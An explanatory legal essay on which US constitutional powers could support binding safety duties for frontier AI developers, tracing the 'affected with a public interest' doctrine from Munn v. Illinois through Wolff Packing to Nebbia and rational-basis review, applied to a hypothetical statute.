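# Legal grounds for binding safety standards on private AI developers: public interest, public utility and the alternatives

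## What a binding AI safety law must have to stand

A binding safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) requires developers to reduce the risk of serious harm, and a government can enforce it by imposing a penalty, issuing an order or refusing a licence. Such a standard would apply to frontier developers, the private firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define these firms by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Most of them have their own safety policies, which they can rewrite, unlike a statute.

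In the United States, a legislature that wants more than company policies must choose among several legal grounds. The oldest is the law of private businesses "affected with a public interest", a phrase courts once used for businesses whose prices and service the state could control. Others are the states' general power to protect health and safety, Congress's power over interstate commerce, lawsuits for damages, and the law of charities, which matters because some developers began as nonprofits. The European Union legislates under its own treaties.

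As of December 2026, California and New York have enacted binding duties for frontier developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, and the EU has binding rules in its AI Act. US federal arrangements are largely voluntary. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September as a set of promises. The federal government has used compulsion at least once, in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

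### The example statute

Arguments about legal grounds go wrong quickly when "regulating AI" can mean anything from a reporting form to a price cap. It helps to have one law in view. Suppose a legislature passes a statute, the example statute from here on, that places four duties on every frontier developer:

1. Disclosure: publish a safety framework, meaning a document that describes the serious harms its models might cause and what it does to prevent them, and report serious incidents to the state.
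2. Audit: pass an examination by an independent auditor.
3. Licence: obtain the state's permission before releasing any model above a set threshold.
4. Service: serve all customers on equal terms, at prices the state has approved.

The example statute is invented, but most of its provisions resemble real ones. Publishing a safety framework is one of four measures that CSIS found repeatedly in state bills, European rules and industry proposals. Compulsory audits have been harder to enact. Legislators removed outside evaluation from drafts of both the California and New York acts before the governors signed them, though Illinois S.B. 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, makes it mandatory. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31,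 2026. The accord might produce much the same audit as the example statute would, but a company that missed the accord's deadline would be breaking a promise rather than the law.

The licence duty has no enacted American counterpart. The closest is a bill of November 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, under which the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release. The measures that CSIS found recurring include nothing like the service duty. That duty comes from the regulation of electricity and telephones, and the example statute includes it because some people propose to treat AI developers as public utilities.

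### Where the power comes from

Anyone defending the example statute in an American court must show both that the government that passed it had the power to do so and that nothing in the Constitution forbids that use of the power.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012, Open Casebook edition), the Supreme Court's decision on the federal health insurance law, Chief Justice John Roberts explained that Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, such as coining money, raising armies and regulating commerce among the states. Congress may not enact a law outside those powers, even if the law would infringe nobody's rights. The states' power does not come from the Constitution, so they need no federal authorisation to punish street crime, run schools or zone land. Courts call this general power to govern for health, safety and welfare the police power, and Congress does not have it.

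So California could pass the example statute without pointing to any clause of the federal Constitution. Congress would have to point to one, and the obvious candidate is its power over interstate commerce. Roberts summarised that power as covering the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things moving in it, and activities that substantially affect it. The last category is broad enough that the Court once applied it to a farmer growing wheat for himself and his own livestock, but it has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on possessing guns near schools because, as Justia's *Federal Police Power* explains, the government's theory would have turned the commerce power into a general police power. Nobody had to show that the ban violated anyone's rights, and a state could have passed the same ban without raising this problem.

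*NFIB* also shows that a law's survival can depend on which power the government cites. The health law required most Americans to hold insurance or make a payment to the tax authority. Roberts concluded that the commerce power could not support an order to buy insurance, because it lets Congress regulate activity, and going without insurance is not an activity. The Court still upheld the same provision under the taxing power, because it could reasonably read the payment as a tax.

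A federal agency also needs a statute to bind private companies. The main presidential order on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their models. The section on the framework states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement, so an official could not cite the order as authority for the licence duty.

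### Limits on a power that exists

A law can fall within Congress's powers and still be invalid. Schultz and Vile note in *Enumerated Powers* that Congress has the power to tax but may not tax in a way that discriminates among religions or hinders freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Legislative Powers of Congress* lists the sources of congressional power but states that it offers no guidance on whether any particular statute is valid.

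State AI laws have already failed in this way. Hawaii and California both passed laws against deceptive AI-generated material in elections. Although states clearly have the power to legislate about their elections, federal courts blocked both laws, reasoning that their breadth could deter parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). In *Lopez*, by contrast, the law failed because Congress lacked the power to pass it.

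The limits that matter most for the example statute are freedom of speech, due process, and the rule that the government must pay for a taking (a seizure of property, or regulation so severe that it counts as one). State law is also subject to preemption, which is its displacement by valid federal law. A sound state safety statute could therefore lose its force if Congress later passed a different one.

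Much of the older law on regulating business grew out of due process. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment binds the federal government in nearly the same words. Courts treat corporations as persons for this purpose. On its face, the clause concerns procedure. The Heritage Foundation, in its commentary on the Constitution, reads it as a guarantee that government will act according to law and not by arbitrary decree, and says that no other provision has produced more disparate or more controversial Supreme Court decisions.

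The clause is controversial because courts use it in two ways. Justia's *Due Process of Law* explains that procedural due process concerns the steps the state must follow (notice, a hearing and a stated basis for the decision), while substantive due process concerns whether the state may apply the law at all, however fair the steps. Suppose a regulator withdraws a licence granted under the example statute. A developer that complains it never heard the reasons, or had no chance to answer them, is making a procedural claim, which careful drafting can meet. A developer that argues no state may require a licence to release software, even after a perfect hearing, is making a substantive claim. Businesses often won substantive claims early in the twentieth century by appealing to liberty of contract, but they very rarely win them now.

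### How closely a court looks

Challengers rarely win because courts apply rational-basis review, under which a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. In the standard example, *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, even though it conceded that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases." It was enough that there was an evil to correct and that a legislature might have thought the law a rational way to correct it.

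The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues to overturn economic regulations, argues in *The Rational Basis Test* that *Lee Optical* took the test to an extreme, since the Court had said in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) that such laws must at least not be arbitrary or discriminatory. Romney's *Real Due Process or Charades Due Process for Economic Regulation?* says that the Court has applied essentially no scrutiny to economic regulation since the New Deal. Both sources criticize the doctrine, and its critics would be the first to point to a stricter version if courts were using one, so their account of how lenient the test has become is good evidence. A state defending the example statute's audit duty would therefore need only a reasonable ground for thinking that audits might help prevent disasters, not proof that they do.

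Under both forms of heightened scrutiny, strict and intermediate, the government bears the burden of justifying a law's purpose and its means. Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, in a speech case, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

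In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court explained which test applies to laws that affect speech. Laws that target protected speech because of its content get strict scrutiny, while laws that burden it only incidentally get intermediate scrutiny. Laws that restrict only speech the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscenity, get rational-basis review.

Those categories can be hard to apply, as *Paxton* shows. In 2023 Texas required adult websites to verify the ages of their users. Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content* reports that a federal district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, the court of appeals applied rational-basis review and reversed, and the Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. Only the choice of strict scrutiny changed the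 result. Texas had asked for rational-basis review, the most lenient test, but the Supreme Court refused because age checks inevitably burden adults who have a right to see the material, and a weaker test might let legislatures disguise an effort to suppress speech.

It is less certain which test applies when a law mainly regulates conduct and only incidentally affects speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that the Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny for such laws and sometimes something close to rational basis. This matters for AI because courts can apply different tests to different clauses of the same statute. The audit duty looks like ordinary business regulation, but the disclosure duty makes a company publish statements about its own products, and a developer will argue that this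 is compelled speech.

### Controlling prices and controlling dangers

A state can regulate a business to control the terms on which it deals with its customers, or to control the harm it might do. Most confusion about AI developers as "utilities" comes from failing to distinguish these two purposes.

Control of the bargain between a company and its customers covers price, service and entry to the market. For example, a state commission approves the rates of an electricity company with a regional monopoly, requires it to connect every household in its territory, and may stop a rival from building a second set of wires there. The usual reason is that customers have no other supplier. Control of safety covers how a product performs, such as whether the wires are insulated or the brakes work. An Associated Press report carried as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a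 la Casa Blanca* contrasts AI with the car industry, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. That agency does not set the price of cars or decide who may buy them.

Economic regulation and safety regulation can each exist without the other. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle federal control of airline fares and routes, but federal safety certification of aircraft and pilots continued. The two also protect different people. Rate regulation protects customers, but the catastrophes defined in current state frontier AI bills could harm people who had never bought anything from the developer, and a fair price for the model would not protect them. According to CSIS, the thresholds for these catastrophes start at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

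Proposals about AI often use two terms from the law of the bargain, "public utility" and "common carrier". A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service, such as water or power, and must serve the public at reasonable prices, which the state often has to approve. A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for anyone and must not discriminate among its customers. Railways and ferries are the classic examples. A telephone company can be both. Utilities and carriers share a duty to serve, which means they must supply every customer who asks and pays, on similar terms.

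Neither term describes how dangerous a business is. A ferry is a common carrier because it accepts all customers, while the rules on life jackets apply to private boats too. Many states do hold carriers to an unusually high degree of care towards their passengers, but that rule mainly applies in lawsuits after someone gets hurt. For most of the period before 1934, courts required a special justification before a state could fix a private business's prices, but they generally let states inspect businesses and set safety rules without one.

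Licences are the awkward case because every licence literally controls entry. The grounds on which the state can refuse one determine whether it is also a control on the market. Anyone who passes the test gets a driving licence, however many drivers there are already. A city that caps the number of taxis, by contrast, refuses permits to qualified drivers in order to manage the market. The example statute's licence duty works like a driving licence as long as the regulator may refuse only because a model is unsafe. If the regulator could also refuse because existing developers met demand, the licence would become a control on the market, and its defenders would need an economic reason for it as well as a safety one.

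The service duty is therefore the only part of the example statute that belongs to the law of utilities and carriers. The disclosure, audit and licence duties are safety rules like those that states apply to boilers, elevators and restaurant kitchens, whether or not the owner is a public utility.

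## How courts used "affected with a public interest" before 1934

The oldest legal support for a duty to serve everyone at a fair price, like the one in the example statute, is *De Portibus Maris*, a treatise on English ports by the seventeenth-century chief justice Sir Matthew Hale. American courts know it mainly through the extracts Chief Justice Morrison Waite quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877).

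Hale wrote that a man could set up a wharf or a crane in a port and charge whatever he and his customers agreed. But if everyone who came to the port had to use his wharf, either because the crown had licensed no other or because the port was new and nobody had built another, his charges had to be "reasonable and moderate". Hale said the wharf and crane were then "affected with a public interest" and ceased to be *juris privati* (of private right) only. They were still partly of private right, so the owner kept the wharf and could profit from it, but the public now had a claim to use it on fair terms.

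Hale applied similar reasoning to ferries. Anyone could keep a boat for his own family, but a man who ran a common ferry had to operate it at proper times, keep the boat in good order and charge a reasonable toll, or be fined. English judges later extended the wharf rule to warehouses. In *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), a London dock company had the only warehouses where importers could store certain wines before paying duty on them. Lord Ellenborough accepted that people may generally set whatever price they like for their own property, but held that a company with a monopoly had to serve the public on reasonable terms in return.

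### The Chicago grain elevators

In the 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin responded to political pressure by capping what railroads and grain elevators could charge, according to Oxford University Press's introduction to *Munn*. The elevators were huge warehouses, named after the steam machinery that lifted grain into their bins. Those in Chicago stood between the railway tracks and the river harbour, and much of the grain that seven or eight western states sent to the Atlantic coast passed through them.

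An Illinois act of 1871 required grain elevator operators in large cities to get a licence, post a $10,000 bond and publish their rates every January. They could charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage and half a cent for each further fifteen days. Munn & Scott, a firm that had built its elevator in 1862 with its own money, did not get a licence or post a bond, and kept charging its old, higher rates. A Chicago court fined it $100.

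The Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. Waite noted that legislatures in England and America had long capped the prices of ferrymen, bakers, millers, innkeepers and others, and that before the Fourteenth Amendment nobody had supposed such laws necessarily took property without due process. In his view, the amendment did not change that. He then applied Hale's principle to Chicago, where fourteen elevators had about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all and agreed on prices each year. Waite called this a "virtual" monopoly whose members stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from all who passed.

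The Court rejected Munn & Scott's other arguments, that the business was new and that the firm had built its elevator before the law existed. It said that if any facts could justify the act, it had to presume those facts existed, and that people who thought a legislature had abused its power should go to the polls.

In *Munn*, Waite described a monopoly like Hale's wharf, but he stated the principle much more broadly. He wrote that property takes on a public interest when its use makes it "of public consequence" and affects "the community at large", which is true of almost any big business. For the next half-century, lawyers argued over whether *Munn* covered only monopolies or every important business.

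Justice Stephen Field's dissent attacked the broad version. If the public's concern were enough, he wrote, a legislature could fix house rents, or the prices of cloth, machinery and books. Illinois's constitution had declared elevators to be "public warehouses", but Field thought this changed nothing, just as calling a man a public tailor would not make him one. (Waite agreed that the label was not enough, but thought the facts made the elevators public.) Field read Hale as speaking only of property that its owner had dedicated to public use, or that came with a government privilege. He also argued that property is valuable for its use and income, so a state that sets the price low enough has in effect seized the property.

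Yet Field accepted safety rules. A state could require thick walls and theatre exits, ban inflammable building materials and the storage of explosives, and keep out trades that might infect the air. He saw "no end" of such regulations, and none of them depended on what the owner charged. Field would have struck down the service duty in the example statute, but the rules he accepted closely resemble the audit duty.

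### From a monopoly to six hundred competitors

The Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn* in *Budd v. New York* (1892). New York had capped grain elevator charges in its largest cities at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. J. Talman Budd, who managed an elevator in Buffalo, charged one cent, and a court fined him $250. The justices upheld the law for elevators in Buffalo and for those in New York harbour, including floating ones. They described the elevators as links in a chain of transport and found that the record showed "an actual monopoly". *Budd* therefore left open whether a state could cap prices in a competitive business.

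Justice David Brewer, dissenting with two others, proposed a distinction that opponents of price control used for decades. He argued that property is in public *use* when the state could have provided the service itself and everyone has a right to demand it, as with a railway. The public has an *interest* in far more than that. Everyone in a village has an interest in the prices and opening hours of its only shop, for example, but that does not entitle them to run it. Brewer also gave little weight to the monopoly, because no law protected the Buffalo elevators from competition and anyone with enough money could build another.

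The business regulated in *Brass v. Stoeser* (1894) was hardly a monopoly. Norman Brass owned a small grain elevator beside the railway at Grand Harbor, North Dakota, a village of fewer than a hundred people. The elevator had cost about $3,000, and he used it mainly to store wheat he bought and resold. The state had about 600 elevators and grain warehouses, run by more than 125 competing owners. Land for a new elevator cost as little as $1.25 an acre, and a farmer could build a granary big enough for an average farm for $150. A farmer named Louis Stoeser brought Brass 58 bushels and offered the legal maximum of two cents a bushel, but Brass refused to take the grain for less than two and a half. The state courts ordered him to take it.

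The Supreme Court affirmed the order five to four. Brass's lawyers had conceded that *Munn* and *Budd* were right and argued only that conditions in North Dakota were different. Justice George Shiras replied that such differences were for "those who make, not for those who interpret, the laws". If a legislature could control grain storage in Chicago, it could control it in a village. Brass could have stayed outside the law by storing only his own grain. Brewer, writing for the dissenters, asked where monopoly would end and the freedom of business begin. *Brass* is probably the best precedent of the period for a duty to serve, because the Court made a small firm with many competitors accept a customer at the state's price.

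In *German Alliance Insurance Company v. Lewis* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine from businesses that used physical property, such as the grain elevator in *Brass*, to fire insurance, which consisted of promises. A Kansas law of 1909 required fire insurers to file their rates with a state superintendent, who could order them raised or lowered. He ordered a 12 percent cut on many kinds of risk. The company argued that a state could set prices only for services the public had a right to demand, and that nobody had a right to demand an insurance policy. Justice Joseph McKenna called that distinction artificial. He wrote that the business was what mattered and that property was only its instrument. He also read *Brass* as having removed any requirement that the business be a monopoly.

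McKenna had to explain why insurance differed from ordinary trade. He reasoned that insurers spread the loss from a fire across thousands of policyholders, so everyone insured depends on the company staying solvent. He added that businesses could hardly operate without cover, and that underwriters set their rates together, so customers had to accept them or go without. Justice Joseph Lamar, dissenting with two others, began by pointing out that the case did not concern a statute about safety or morals. He predicted that McKenna's reasoning would let a state fix the price of newspapers, crops and labour. McKenna denied this, but his opinion gave later judges little basis for striking down such laws.

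### Wolff Packing and Taft's three classes

Kansas tested the limits of that reasoning in 1920 with a statute declaring that the production of food, clothing and fuel was affected with a public interest, along with transport and public utilities. The statute created a three-judge Court of Industrial Relations, which could fix wages and other terms of employment when a labour dispute endangered the public peace or health. Workers could resign individually but could not strike against the terms the judges set.

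The case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court involved a small slaughterhouse. The Charles Wolff Packing Company had 300 employees, $600,000 in capital stock and $7 million in annual sales, and many Kansas packers were larger. It had lost $100,000 the previous year and cut wages. After the meat cutters' union complained, the industrial court ordered wage increases that would have cost the company more than $400 a week, while conceding that the company could not pay them without operating at a loss. The company refused. The Kansas Supreme Court appointed a commissioner to examine the facts. He found too little evidence of any emergency, but the court overruled him and upheld the order.

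In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), Chief Justice William Howard Taft reversed, and no justice dissented. Taft sorted the businesses that courts had described as clothed with a public interest into three classes:

1. Businesses that operate under a public grant of privileges, which expressly or by implication obliges them to serve any member of the public. Railways, other common carriers and public utilities belong here.
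2. A few old occupations, such as keeping an inn, a cab or a grist mill, whose special status had survived from the days when Parliament and colonial legislatures regulated every trade.
3. Businesses that began as private but have come to hold "such a peculiar relation to the public" that regulation follows. Taft cited the grain elevator and fire insurance cases for this class.

A state could not put a business in the third class simply by saying so. Taft wrote that its declaration was "not conclusive" and that judges would always examine the circumstances that had supposedly made a private business public, so after *Wolff* a state had to persuade a court. Waite had said something similar about the Illinois constitution, but he had also presumed every fact in the legislature's favour, and in *Brass* Shiras had refused to weigh the facts at all.

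Taft based the test Kansas had to meet on his reading of the earlier cases. For nearly all businesses in the third class, he wrote, the public interest came from "the indispensable nature of the service" together with the "exorbitant charges and arbitrary control" that customers might suffer without regulation. Kansas easily met the first part of the test, since food is as indispensable as anything people buy. It failed the second because packers competed across the whole country, competition set Wolff's prices, and even the Kansas court had admitted that closing the plant would not greatly inconvenience the state.

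Taft's historical argument was weaker than his economic one. He said that nobody since the adoption of the Constitution had supposed that a state could fix the prices of the butcher, the baker or the tailor. But Waite had listed bakers among the trades whose prices legislatures customarily capped, and had relied on an 1841 Alabama decision about a city's power to regulate the price of bread. The justices of the 1920s largely created the rule that exempted what Taft called the "common callings" from price regulation.

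Taft never decided whether food preparation belonged to the third class. Even if it did, he said, the state's power to control rates to check a monopoly did not automatically include the power to control wages. The state also could not force an owner in the third class to stay open. A railway that had accepted a franchise had to keep running unless it faced continuous losses, but an owner whose business had become public only through changed conditions "may stop at will". Kansas relied on *Wilson v. New* (1917), in which the Court had let Congress set railway wages to avert a national strike. Taft answered that *Wilson* had gone "to the border line" even though it involved a common carrier and a national emergency.

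The part of *Wolff* most useful to a safety regulator is Taft's remark about health regulation, which he made only as a contrast to fixing wages and prices. He observed that states had long regulated food preparation to protect workers' health and, through inspection and supervision, the public's health, but had never fixed its wages or prices. He treated inspection as something any business might have to accept, and he allowed it without asking whether a packing house was affected with a public interest. Kansas could therefore keep inspecting Wolff's meat after it lost the power to set the company's wages.

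### Theatre tickets, job agencies, gasoline and ice

Taft had said that courts would have to draw the line gradually, case by case. Over the next nine years the justices ruled against one state after another. New York had declared theatre admission prices a matter affected with a public interest and banned reselling tickets for more than fifty cents above the printed price. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the cap in *Tyson & Brother v. Banton* (1927), with Justice George Sutherland treating the right to set a price as an inherent part of owning property. Gordon explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Tyson & Brother v. Banton*, that the law fell because the theatre business did not fit Taft's categories.

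Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the whole inquiry misguided. In his dissent, which Justice Louis Brandeis joined, he argued that a state legislature may do whatever it sees fit unless an express constitutional prohibition stops it. The New York statute also required ticket resellers to hold a licence, and two years earlier the Court had upheld a $25 fine on a man who had none. New York could therefore license theatre ticket resellers but could not regulate their prices.

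In *Ribnik v. McBride* (1928), a New Jersey official had refused a licence to an employment agent because he thought the agent's fees were too high. The Court held that the state could not control the fees, but it left intact the state's power to license agencies and police their abuses. The importance of jobs to the public was not enough to justify controlling the fees. A year later, in *Williams v. Standard Oil Company of Louisiana* (1929), the Court struck down a Tennessee law that let a state official set gasoline prices. Many people depended on gasoline by then, but the Court considered it an ordinary commodity sold by competing businesses.

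*New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* (1932) concerned entry to a market. Oklahoma had declared the manufacture and sale of ice a public business and required a licence to enter it, which the state could refuse if existing plants already met the local need. Ernest Liebmann opened a plant in Oklahoma City without a licence, and New State Ice, which had one, sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann. Sutherland wrote that making ice was as private a business as running a grocery or a dairy, and that a law keeping out newcomers would tend to create monopolies instead of protecting people from them. He noted that the case involved no rule about the purity of the ice or the conditions in which companies made it.

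Brandeis dissented, arguing that ice had become a necessity in a hot state where many homes had no refrigerator, that duplicate plants could waste capital and raise costs, and that a state should be free to try an economic experiment. His view of the Court's role came close to prevailing two years later, when the Court in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) abandoned the closed list of businesses whose prices a state could control.

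The licensing cases show quite precisely where the old doctrine's limits lay. In *Munn*, the Court upheld Illinois's licence requirement in a business whose prices the state could also control. It upheld New York's licence requirement for ticket resellers even though it struck down the price cap in the same statute. It struck down Oklahoma's licence requirement because the state could use it to turn away a competent applicant if the town already had enough ice. None of these rulings prevented a state from refusing a licence to a plant that made dirty ice.

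### A frontier developer in Taft's classes

Had the *Wolff* justices reviewed the example statute, Taft's classes would have mattered only for the service duty, because the other three requirements are safety rules as long as the regulator refuses licences on safety grounds alone. A developer challenging those three would have needed a different argument, such as that they did nothing for safety. That argument sometimes worked, as it did against a limit on bakers' hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905).

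The service duty would have had to fit one of the classes. The developer would say that it does not belong with the railways and utilities, because it holds no franchise and received no special privileges in return for a promise to serve. The state might reply that the licence required by the example statute is itself such a grant. This looks circular, because the state would be requiring a licence for a business that anyone could previously enter, then treating the licence as a favour to be repaid. Oklahoma lost when it tried much the same with ice, declaring the business public and requiring a licence to enter it.

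The class of inns, cabs and grist mills depends on long history, and an AI developer has none. That leaves the class of businesses that have become public through changed conditions, where both sides would have had arguments. The state would start with *Munn*, in which Waite applied an old principle to a new, fast-growing industry that a few firms controlled. It would add *German Alliance* to show that a business can qualify without a wharf or a grain elevator, and without an existing duty to serve, if other businesses cannot do without it. It might also argue that a company able to cut off any customer from the most capable models has the "arbitrary control" that worried Taft.

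The developer would cite *Wolff*, in which Kansas lost because packers competed, even though food was also indispensable. A small number of firms would not be enough to show that competition was absent. Fewer companies signed the White House accord than controlled Chicago's elevators, but the Chicago operators also agreed on prices with one another. The state would need evidence of similar coordination, or proof that customers could not realistically switch suppliers. Under *Brass* the legislature could have judged that evidence, but after *Wolff* the courts did. Because the courts had already rejected public-interest claims for gasoline and ice, the developer would probably have won.

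Evidence that a model could help someone kill thousands of people would not have changed this, because it would not have shown exorbitant charges or arbitrary control. The state would have used that evidence to defend the audit and the licence.

Even if the state had won, it would have gained less power than a utility regulator usually has. An owner in the third class could stop at will, even if the business was profitable. A developer that disliked the state's price could therefore have withdrawn its model from sale, and nothing in *Munn* or *Wolff* would have let the state order the developer to resume selling it.

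## What the doctrine became after 1934

In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for much less than it cost to produce. A legislative committee heard 254 witnesses and wrote a 473-page report. The committee blamed a surplus that nobody could store and the price-cutting that followed, and it warned that farmers who earned too little might grow careless about contamination. In 1933 the legislature created a Milk Control Board with power to set retail prices, and the board ordered shops to charge at least nine cents a quart.

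Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents. He was in effect giving the bread away, which the law treated as an illegal discount on the milk. After a court convicted him, he relied on the rule under which Kansas, Tennessee and Oklahoma had lost. He argued that a state could fix prices only in a business affected with a public interest. He said this meant a public utility, a business with a government franchise or a duty to serve everyone, or a natural monopoly, and that a grocer selling milk was none of these.

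### The milk case

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Nebbia's conviction by five votes to four in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Justice Owen Roberts, who wrote the opinion, conceded almost everything Nebbia had said about the trade. Dairying was not a public utility in the accepted sense, nobody had suggested a monopoly, and milk dealers did not depend on a public franchise. But New York already quarantined sick herds, regulated barns and licensed milk plants, and Roberts found no constitutional principle that allowed a state those controls but barred it from controlling the price.

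He then redefined "affected with a public interest" as the equivalent of "subject to the exercise of the police power", and wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of such businesses. Milk was now affected with a public interest if the state had an adequate reason to regulate it. Due process required only that the law have a reasonable relation to a proper purpose and be neither arbitrary nor discriminatory.

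Roberts claimed that *Munn* had meant this all along, which is doubtful. He said that Munn & Scott's business could not fairly be called a monopoly and that Waite's "virtual monopoly" referred only to an elevator's good location, but Waite had described nine firms that agreed on prices every year. Roberts had better support in *Brass*, which involved six hundred competing elevators, and in the usury laws, which cap what one private person may charge another for a loan. He explained away the cases that states had lost in the 1920s as findings that particular laws were arbitrary, but the justices who decided those cases had said much more broadly that states had no power to set prices in ordinary trades.

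Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, argued that if the phrase meant only that the public had a serious concern in a business, Waite's careful comparison of elevators with ferries and mills would have been pointless. McReynolds also thought the milk order could not work. It raised the shop price but let dealers pay farmers whatever they liked, when there was too much milk and customers had too little money. He compared it to a law that fought fires by making householders pour oil on their roofs.

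The majority answered that price-cutting by shops might wreck the wholesale prices on which farmers depended. McReynolds may well have had the better economic argument, but under the majority's rule that could not help Nebbia. McReynolds believed that the Court "must have regard to the wisdom of the enactment", while Roberts called judges "both incompetent and unauthorized" to consider it.

### What a state must now prove

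The argument continued after *Nebbia*. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women in 1936 and changed course on wages only in 1937, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. By 1941 all the dissenters of 1934 had left the Court, and that year it discarded what remained of the old test in *Olsen v. Nebraska*.

Nebraska had capped a private employment agency's fee at ten percent of a worker's first month's pay. One agency refused to accept the cap, so the state's secretary of labour withheld its licence. The Nebraska Supreme Court sided with the agency because of *Ribnik*, the 1928 decision that had stopped New Jersey from regulating agency fees in a similar way. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Ribnik*, explaining that *Nebbia* had discarded the test used in that decision.

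The agencies also argued that, even without the old test, a state needed special circumstances to justify fixing prices, and that competition from public, charitable and union job agencies already kept fees down. Justice William O. Douglas replied for the Court that Nebraska did not have to show that any evil persisted despite the competition. The Court had counted evidence of competition against Kansas in *Wolff*, but now left it for legislators to weigh.

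Douglas also wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), which concerned an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription. After hearing evidence, the trial court had found that an optician could measure a broken lens with ordinary skill and a mechanical device, and that the rule therefore did nothing for anyone's health. Douglas largely accepted those facts but suggested reasons the legislature "might have" had for the rule. Opticians might need prescriptions often enough to justify requiring one every time, or the rule might lead more people to have their eyes examined, which would help doctors catch diseases early. He did not ask whether any legislator had actually thought so.

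*Lee Optical* also helps a state that wants to regulate only the largest AI companies. Oklahoma's law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, and the opticians complained of unequal treatment. Douglas answered that reform "may take one step at a time" and that a legislature may deal with one part of a problem and neglect the rest. The example statute applies only to frontier developers, so a developer just above the threshold could complain that a rival just below it builds nearly as dangerous models. Under *Lee Optical*, that complaint would almost certainly fail.

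A state legislature therefore does not need to show that AI is affected with a public interest. It never needed to for disclosure, audits or a licence based on safety, and *Nebbia* removed the requirement for the price control in the service duty too. That duty would probably have failed under Taft's classes, but it would not fail on the same ground today. *Nebbia* helps less with the rest of the duty. It concerned the price of sales that a grocer chose to make, and he was free to stop stocking milk, so the case does not settle whether a state may order a developer to accept a customer.

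Congress would gain no power by showing that AI is "affected with a public interest". That phrase only lifted a limit on governments that already had authority to act. Roberts wrote in *Nebbia* that the United States has the power to promote the general welfare "touching the matters committed to it by the Constitution". In 1935 Congress declared coal mining to be affected with a "national public interest" in a law that regulated coal prices and miners' working conditions. The Supreme Court struck the law down the next year in *Carter v. Carter Coal Company*, because it thought labour relations in the mines lay outside the commerce power. Later justices have read that power far more broadly. A federal AI law would still have to rest on it, or on another listed power, whatever Congress declared about the public interest.

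### Judges who want a stricter test

Critics of the lenient test can quote *Nebbia*. In one passage Roberts asked only for a "reasonable relation" between a law and its purpose, but in another he required the relation to be "real and substantial". If courts enforced the second version, a state would have to show that its law did some good.

The critics mainly worry that businesses use regulation to keep out competitors. The Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)* points out that the company that sued belonged to a national chain and that Oklahoma's law also stopped out-of-state retailers from advertising, facts that Douglas's discussion of eye disease partly obscures. The legal scholar Randy Barnett, in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004), proposed a "presumption of liberty" that would make the government justify any law restricting peaceful conduct.

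Some federal judges agree. In *Hettinga v. United States* (2012), another milk case, Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that deference to economic laws leaves interest groups unchecked, but she voted to uphold the law because precedent required it. A federal appeals court went further in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) and let Louisiana monks sell their wooden coffins without a funeral director's licence. It held that protecting funeral directors from competition was not a legitimate purpose in itself and found the state's other explanations irrational.

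A start-up could use that decision to challenge the example statute's licence if it believed the licence existed to protect established developers. The decision would be much less useful against the audit duty, because preventing mass deaths is a legitimate purpose on any view.

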